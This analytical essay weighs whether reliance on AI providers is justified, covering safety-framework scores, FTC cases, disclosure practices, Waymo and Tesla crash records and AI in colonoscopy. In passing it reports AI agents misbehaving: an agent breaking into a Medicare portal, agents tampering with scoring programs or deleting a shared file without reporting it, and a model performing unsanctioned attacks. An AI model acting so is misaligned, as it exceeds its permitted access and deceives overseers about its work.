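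People can make both kinds of mistake at once, because one concerns how good a system is now and the other how quickly it is changing. Human Progress republished results from a test using paid freelance projects that illustrate this. When the test came out, the best AI agent did 2.5% of the projects as well as a paid professional. Fable 5 later managed 16.1%. A forecast of 5% would have been far too low, but a client who assumed that Fable 5's work was good enough to use would still have been wrong about five times in six.

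People also get their evidence about the two questions from different places. Users often can't tell when a fluent answer is wrong, which makes the system look better than it is. Users who never ask it anything hard see much less of its progress. Outdated pessimism can also do harm if it keeps people who gave up on chatbots in 2024 from asking questions that a current model would get right. Someone who expects slow progress has not thought much about the risks of next year's systems, so using today's systems can hardly count as accepting those risks.

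### Which mistakes spoil the weighing

Overrating a system does not always lead to a bad decision. If Priya believes that the chatbot gets 1% of bus times wrong when it actually gets 3% wrong, she is still right not to check them, because checking is worthwhile for her only above an error rate of about 4.2%. The Aalto results show that people can, on average, overrate the work they do with AI, but they do not show how often this would change a decision.

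Mistakes about an AI system's reliability on particular tasks do more damage than mistakes about its overall reliability. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of everyday questions wrong and 20% of medical ones, and one question in ten is medical. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. A user who correctly believes the overall rate is about 4%, but assumes it also applies to medical questions, underestimates the risk by a factor of five where an error could hurt her most. The developers in METR's first trial may have made a similar mistake by expecting tools that were useful elsewhere to save them time on projects they already knew well.

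The people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell which answers were right. People can still weigh a risk without knowing which cases will go wrong, as airline passengers can without knowing which plane will crash. If Ruth knew that one dosing answer in 500 was harmful, she could decide whether to rely on such answers. But if she can't recognise the wrong ones, she can't count them, so years of using the chatbot may teach her very little about its error rate. Somebody else has to measure the error rate for questions like hers and tell her what it is, and the provider is usually best placed to do both.

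## Whether providers' documents and official records support trust in them

Ruth cannot count the chatbot's wrong answers herself, so she has to depend on someone who can. The third premise of the defence is that she can reasonably depend on the provider, because it risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Surveys show that many people, especially Americans, are wary of AI companies, but they could be mistaken. The companies' documents and the records of courts and regulators are better evidence of whether the companies deserve trust.

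### Trusting a maker without inspecting the product

People have good reason to get into lifts without examining the cables. The manufacturer knows how to build a lift, and if it finds a faulty brake in one, it warns the owners of the others. If a lift falls, the cause of the passengers' injuries is clear, and they can sue. An independent inspector also checks each lift regularly. Trust in an AI provider would be reasonable on the same grounds, which are competence, honest disclosure, liability for harm and outside checks. A provider need not be perfect on all four, since strict inspectors can partly make up for a secretive manufacturer.

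The third premise relies mostly on reputation and liability, which work only when somebody traces the harm to the company. Suppose again that errors in dosing answers cause expected harm equivalent to losing £100 per answer. If a pharmacist could catch these errors for £5 per answer, hiring one would be well worth it. But if only one injured patient in 100 discovers that the chatbot was to blame and wins compensation, the provider expects to pay just £1 per answer, which is less than the pharmacist would cost.

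### What companies have promised in writing

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for all 12 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard.

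Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted the best provision any of the 12 companies had written for each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have promised much more by copying existing provisions.

Scores were especially low for *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that an organisation commits itself not to exceed. Most companies described harms they wanted to prevent, but none said how likely such a harm would have to be before the company would stop. None documented a process for setting a tolerance. Scores for seeking guidance on it from the public or regulators were almost universally 0%. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning research and information shared through industry forums, which is not the same as asking the public. Companies have no documented way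 of finding out what risk the public would tolerate, which weakens any argument they base on public tolerance.

Many of the promises also leave the company free to decide later. Several frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" even for major steps like pausing development. OpenAI and Anthropic each kept a clause that let them judge their safeguards against their competitors'. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival developed an equally dangerous model without them. Such clauses are defensible, since one company's caution prevents little harm if a dangerous model is already available elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

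The scores have several limitations, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They scored written commitments rather than conduct, so a careful company that writes little down does badly, and a company that breaks its promises can do well. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. A company could also get credit for a process that works badly. The benchmark is deliberately high and comes from SaferAI's own earlier work. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

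Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. The new version may not be an improvement, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments in earlier revisions without clear justification. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on how capable a model could be before extra safeguards applied, but the final version left them out. By the time the final version was released, Grok 4's results on hacking tests had exceeded the draft's limits.

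The main problem for Ruth is that the frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks, so even a score of 100% would not help her judge how often a chatbot gets gabapentin doses wrong. At most, the frameworks are evidence of how a company treats risk when it knows regulators and journalists will read what it writes.

### Who should set the tolerance

SaferAI based its criteria on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which defines risk tolerance as the total risk from AI that society is willing to accept. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle set it through democratically legitimate processes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive took much the same view of nuclear power.

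Their model is aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration, not Boeing or Airbus, decides how often a failure may prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely. The limit is less than once per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach that limit with one such failure about every 333 years. The company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied don't set a limit on how often failures may occur.

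| Organisation | Harm it describes | Highest probability it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
| Meta | A list of catastrophes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | Not stated |
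| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | Less than one per billion flight hours |

Campos and colleagues point out that a developer that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are enough. Most outsiders can't work out what that tolerance is. Until regulators take over, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their tolerance, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

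A developer could object that nobody knows the probability of an AI-assisted attack well enough to compare it with a limit. Aviation engineers have decades of failure data, and a probability estimated without such data might give false reassurance. Campos and colleagues partly accept this, and suggest starting with limits on the probability of specified events, such as a 10% chance per year that a chatbot enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. But probably nobody could tell a 10% chance from a 5% or 20% one.

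The objection is much weaker for everyday errors, because a provider can measure them. If pharmacists checked a random sample of 1,500 dosing answers and found no harmful ones, the provider could be about 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers was below 1 in 500. The check would take one pharmacist a little over three weeks at five minutes an answer. A regulator could therefore set a tolerance for wrong doses now and require providers to show they meet it, although providers would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

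Written promises now have some legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. For OpenAI, the maximum fine is about a cent per paying customer. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, because they face fines only for breaking the promises they make.

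### Regulators and false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and several of its cases concern AI products that did not do what the sellers claimed. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called the world's first robot lawyer. According to the FTC's complaint of September 2024, the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 under an order the FTC finalised in February 2025. Workado advertised a program that it said could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than a coin toss. In August 2025 it finalised an order barring Workado from making such claims without evidence.

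In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews, as an undue burden on AI innovation. This was a limited retreat from policing false claims, because the complaint against Rytr was mainly that customers could use its tool to deceive other people. DoNotPay and Workado, by contrast, had made claims about their own products that they could not support.

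These cases give customers some reason to believe a specific claim by an American company, since a false one can be expensive. They help Ruth much less, because a provider that never says how often its chatbot gets doses wrong has made no claim about this for the FTC to test. The FTC's orders against DoNotPay and Workado also did not require other companies to publish an error rate.

The FTC's newest inquiries are broader and involve much bigger companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had sent each company 50 pages of demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing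 and privacy. On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing, so neither company's customers should conclude much from it yet. Politics may also play a part. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi thought the focus on the company's executives appeared to confirm this. Still, the inquiries could reveal more than a company's reputation does, because the FTC can compel a company to hand over records it would prefer to keep private.

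### Terms that return the checking to the user

Providers advertise what their systems can do and limit their responsibility in their terms of service. In the terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI told people not to treat its answers as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It required them to evaluate an answer's accuracy before using it, with human review where appropriate. It also capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, which came to $240 for someone who had paid $20 a month for a year.

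Some courts may not enforce the cap. British law, for instance, doesn't let a business limit its liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. The cap also wouldn't bind Omar, who never agreed to any terms, but he would have to find out that his doctor had used a chatbot before he could make a claim.

OpenAI's terms also covered Omar indirectly. They forbade customers to use output about a person to make decisions with a material effect on that person, and listed medical decisions as an example. If Omar's doctor used an ordinary personal account to ask about his dose, she probably broke this rule. The rule would have protected him if anyone had enforced it, but OpenAI can't easily tell a doctor who is setting a dose from one who is revising for an exam.

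A company is being honest when it says that its product makes mistakes, and no provider could guarantee every answer to a billion people. Requiring users to check answers is also reasonable when the user is a doctor with a drug reference on her desk. But many people who ask ChatGPT about their health, such as a parent at two in the morning, have no practical way to evaluate the answer, and the terms they accepted still require them to check it. This requirement conflicts with the third premise, which was supposed to cover users who rely on the provider because they can't judge the answers themselves.

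### The Air Canada ruling

In a small Canadian case from 2024, a tribunal rejected a similar move. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow claims after travel, as another page of its website explained, and it refused to pay.

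Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

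The ruling is encouraging for anyone who relies on a deployer's chatbot, but it is narrower than some commentary suggests. It came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada was the deployer, so the tribunal didn't decide what a chatbot's maker owes to the people who use it. The loss was also unusually easy to prove, because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, a published policy that contradicted it and a bill for the difference. Ruth fell three weeks after a conversation she may have deleted, and she has none of this evidence.

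### Selling automation and then pointing to the human

Companies that sell AI systems to other organisations have another way to pass on responsibility. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* describes vendors who win customers by promising full automation and fewer staff. When the tool fails, they point to the fine print, which says nobody should use it without human oversight.

The essay's first example is a tool that predicted when a public beach in Toronto would be safe for swimming. Its developer claimed an accuracy of over 90%, but the beach stayed open on most days when the water was unsafe. Both can be true. If the water is unsafe on 10 days out of 100, a tool that always predicts "safe" is 90% accurate and misses every dangerous day. The Toronto tool did worse than the old method of testing the water for bacteria. City officials said a human always made the final decision,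 but they didn't answer questions about how often that person had overruled the tool.

The other case that best fits the pattern is a model that the American company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient was already on antibiotics, which usually meant that a doctor had spotted the infection. Epic counted these cases as successes. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers found that the model did far worse than Epic had claimed and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Epic answered that hospitals use such tools within "robust clinical workflows". About a year later, it stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

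False alarms alone don't make a screening tool unacceptable, since doctors might gladly check eight patients to find one with sepsis. But the Michigan researchers also found that the model missed about two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis, which is much harder to excuse.

The essay collects failures without estimating how common they are, and its examples are prediction tools that predate today's chatbots. Its criticism also doesn't apply to every vendor that recommends human review. It is deceptive for a vendor to describe a product one way when setting the price and another way when answering complaints, but a vendor that tells a hospital from the start to budget for a doctor's time hasn't done this. California's motor vehicle regulator made a related accusation about Tesla's use of the name Autopilot.

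A buyer could test for the switch by asking the vendor for two numbers, the savings after the cost of human review and the share of errors it expects reviewers to catch. If a vendor says that its tool will save a hospital £200,000 a year in staff time and that a doctor must review every output, the vendor should subtract the cost of those reviews from the savings. Experiments with planted errors suggest that even trained doctors can miss many errors, so a vendor that assumes they will catch close to 100% has not adequately explained how its product is safe.

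Some vendors make independent checks impossible. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* reports that Epic and Northpointe, which makes a tool for predicting reoffending, were among the companies that cited trade secrets when outsiders asked to examine their models. Customers seldom know much more, because an organisation without its own experts is "buying the tool on faith", with little evidence to support that trust.

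### What companies disclose, and when

The biggest AI companies disclose much more than these vendors. With each major model they usually publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the faults they found, some of them embarrassing. OpenAI has published the share of real ChatGPT answers that contained a major factual error. In September 2026 it went further with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explained how it would track, investigate and disclose cases of AI models acting in ways it had not intended. It published six such cases the same day. One involved an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

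A company that only cared about appearances would be unlikely to volunteer this. But the framework is voluntary, and events in Australia that month showed the risk of letting a company decide when and how to tell people.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the company's past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services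 Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public.

The email arrived 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The government caused some of the later delay. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public, he said the company had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). He dated the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents put it in June. The government said nobody's personal information had been accessed, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive".

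It would be unfair to call this simply a cover-up, because Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach, and the government might never have known about it if OpenAI hadn't searched its records and reported what it found. Companies that search hard for their own failures will have more to report, and if the public punishes them for it, they will search less. But an outsider can't tell a company with few incidents from one that hasn't looked. The Australian government had not chosen to use the agent and had no contract requiring OpenAI to notify it promptly. For third parties like this, the timing of disclosure depended on OpenAI's judgement, and a month's delay followed by an email to a general inbox is not a strong reason to rely on that judgement.

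Investors get much better treatment. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, its prospectus listed 93 pages of risks, according to the title of CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reported that the risks included the FTC's investigation, liability for what AI agents do, and models that had escaped from testing. American companies write such lists because investors can sue them for leaving out something important.

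In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Making that prospectus long would not help much, because 69,800 words take more than four hours to read at ordinary speed, and lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk without saying which ones are likely. One sentence giving the error rate for kidney patients would help Ruth more, provided the company was liable if the sentence was false.

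### How far systems differ, even from one provider

The premise also depends on a provider's reputation being a useful guide to its products. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that allows a partial test of this. For one part of it, researchers gave 20 AI models ordinary tasks to carry out as agents in 25 scenarios, and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. Cheating could mean tampering with the program that scored the work or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

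| Model | Provider | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |

The provider's name is somewhat informative, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and both are Google models. A customer who trusted Google because of her experience with one could be badly wrong about the other. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, so a provider's reputation from last year may be well out of date.

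The figures in the table are less certain than they look. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose rate was also 4.1%, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Building owners usually pay their lift inspectors too, so selling tests to developers doesn't disqualify Gray Swan, but it is a reason to want more than one tester.

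The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions that attackers plant in web pages and documents. Claude models seldom cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, but Claude made far more errors than ChatGPT in Forum AI's test of news questions, though that test used other versions. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier OpenAI model before its release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than its predecessors had. A hospital choosing a system to check doses would therefore need each model's record on that task, and at present it would probably have to test the models itself.

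## What has happened where AI systems are in use

A system that has harmed ten people could be very dangerous if it has served a thousand people, or very safe if it has served a hundred million. To judge it by experience, we need to know how much harm it has done, how much people have used it, and how much harm whatever they used before would have caused. Few AI systems have records this complete. Driverless taxis do, though people were arguing about when to allow them on the road long before the figures existed.

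### The cost of waiting for perfect cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how many more people would die if driverless cars were kept off the road until they were nearly perfect. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes two of their scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait for nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070, so waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

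Very little of this gain comes from the cars as first sold. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer did 1% of the driving, they would save about 37 lives a year. The rest of the gain comes later, as the cars improve and most people switch to them. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars improve faster the more miles they drive on public roads. If developers could learn as much from simulations or from cars with a safety driver, fewer people would die because of the wait.

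Taken further, the same reasoning could excuse releasing cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. At that 1% share, cars that were 10% more dangerous would kill about 37 extra people a year, and a modeler could easily find that later improvements outweighed those deaths. Kalra and Groves didn't propose this, since the early cars they modeled were already safer than the average driver. The difference matters morally because a pedestrian who is safer from the first day has much less to complain about than one who is run over so that later cars can be made safer.

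Kalra thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", partly because a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. She also pointed out that nobody had an accepted way to tell how safe a car was before people used it widely. (Her husband was then president of a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.)

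Apart from the risk of a backlash, this argument for early release doesn't depend on what the public tolerates.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded city by city. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

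| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. All these figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

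Waymo's injury rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because Waymo has to report every injury crash to the federal road safety regulator, while people don't tell the police about roughly a third of theirs. Waymo therefore adjusts the human rate upwards. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The human figures also leave out motorways, where Waymo has driven little, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

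*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which makes the injury rate look better. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that inflate them fell by 82% as well. Empty miles also add driving to each trip. If a robotaxi drives two miles for every mile that a passenger would have driven herself, an 82% reduction per mile is still a 64% reduction per trip.

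The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is the right standard for judging how Waymo affects safety on a city's roads, provided its passengers would otherwise have driven like everyone else. A careful driver with a new car might want a tougher standard. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared injury claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven vehicles.

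Waymo carried out or helped with all of this analysis and has an interest in the answer, but it publishes the underlying data, so outsiders can check its work. The best check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers. It had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

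Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The exact percentages depend partly on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would have reported.

Neither analysis provides much evidence about deaths. At the recent American rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, too few for a useful comparison. The cities also have little or no snow. Passengers in other companies' robotaxis have no comparable evidence that the cars are safe. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for those companies because they don't have to publish their mileage and, unlike Waymo, don't volunteer it.

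Even so, this is strong evidence for keeping Waymo's cars on the streets where they now drive and for letting them expand to similar ones. The deployment also meets Hansson's condition that people exposed to a risk, here pedestrians, should share in the benefit. This evidence could not have justified the first rides, because it didn't exist yet.

### Autopilot and the driver who stopped watching

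Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, steers and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

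The driver, McGee, had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and Tesla blamed him alone. He told the jury that he "trusted the technology too much". In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

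Much of the trial concerned what Tesla had led drivers to expect. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that the name Autopilot itself showed the company's willingness to mislead people. The jury also heard what Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said publicly about the system. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla later argued it was unfair for the jury to hear those statements, that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement, and that dozens of similar cases are in the courts.

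Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, but an appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, asked the appeals court in July to throw out the verdict, arguing in part that it would oblige carmakers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

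In December 2025 California's motor vehicle regulator adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the word "Autopilot" misled buyers, and threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla changed its marketing and avoided the suspension in February 2026. The ruling was about advertising, so it isn't evidence about whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous.

There is also broader evidence than one driver's testimony that overtrust is common. When the federal road safety regulator closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had examined 467 crashes in detail. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit something in front of it although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The regulator described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. IIHS says that driving systems that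 need supervision, not just Tesla's, are monotonous to watch, which tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust them too much.

The count of these 211 crashes does not give a crash rate. Teslas have driven billions of miles on Autopilot, and people who drive without it also crash. Tesla publishes figures that favour Autopilot, but drivers use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. So it remains unclear whether Autopilot has caused more crashes than it has prevented.

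Waymo's record is better evidence than Tesla's because a Waymo has no driver to catch its errors, so any error that leads to a crash is already in the count. Autopilot's safety depends both on how often the car makes errors and on how often the driver catches them, and drivers may catch a smaller share as the car improves. After a hundred uneventful trips, McGee would have had reason to think the car could manage, but not that it could manage while he looked for his phone. McGee chose to rely on the car, but Benavides and Angulo, who had only stopped at the side of a road, had no part in that choice.

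### Doctors' eyes before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at 1,443 of the unaided examinations. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4%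 of those examined without it in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for nearly 28 years on average. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the system's marks and looked less carefully when there were none.

That may be right, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so something else could have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free time to examine patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have been busier, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The patients were slightly younger,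 though the researchers still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex.

Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% when they worked alone before the system arrived. Perhaps their own skill had slipped and the AI made up for half the loss. Or perhaps detection fell in all the examinations for some other reason, and the AI helped as usual. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per 100 examinations in both periods, so there was no sign that they missed more of them.

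A Norwegian trial published in June tested for loss of skill more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

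| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish study. The trial used a different AI system, excluded the smallest polyps and had no comparison group that never used AI. The experienced doctors' results are also consistent with anything from a modest improvement to a drop nearly as large as the one in Poland.

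### Better detection in randomised trials

AI might still be worth having even if it erodes doctors' skills a little. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a review of 48 colonoscopy trials with 38,986 patients, found that the system the Polish clinics used raised the detection rate by 26%. With that increase, a doctor who finds adenomas in 28 out of 100 patients would find them in about 35.

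Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that such trials overstate the benefit of AI. If doctors who are used to AI look less carefully without it, patients examined without AI get worse care than before, and AI looks better by comparison. A trial that covered only the second period at the Polish clinics would have shown a gain from AI of about 3 percentage points, from 22.4% to 25.3%, even though detection was lower than before the clinics had AI.

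AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but no randomised trial has yet shown that using it in colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it (*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*). Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps. The gain in detection may also be small where doctors are already good at finding adenomas. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial at hospitals with high detection rates, AI did not significantly raise the rate, although it helped junior doctors.

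The strongest evidence for AI in screening comes from breast cancer. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either this standard reading or a system in which AI scored each mammogram for risk, one radiologist read most of them, and two read the riskiest. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, or roughly 75 more cancers if each group had about 53,000 women. They also had 44% less reading to do. False alarms did not rise significantly, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

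Finding more cancers could be bad if the extra ones would never have caused harm. One way to check is to count *interval cancers*, which appear between screenings and which the radiologists may therefore have missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI was at least as good as two radiologists, and AI met that standard.

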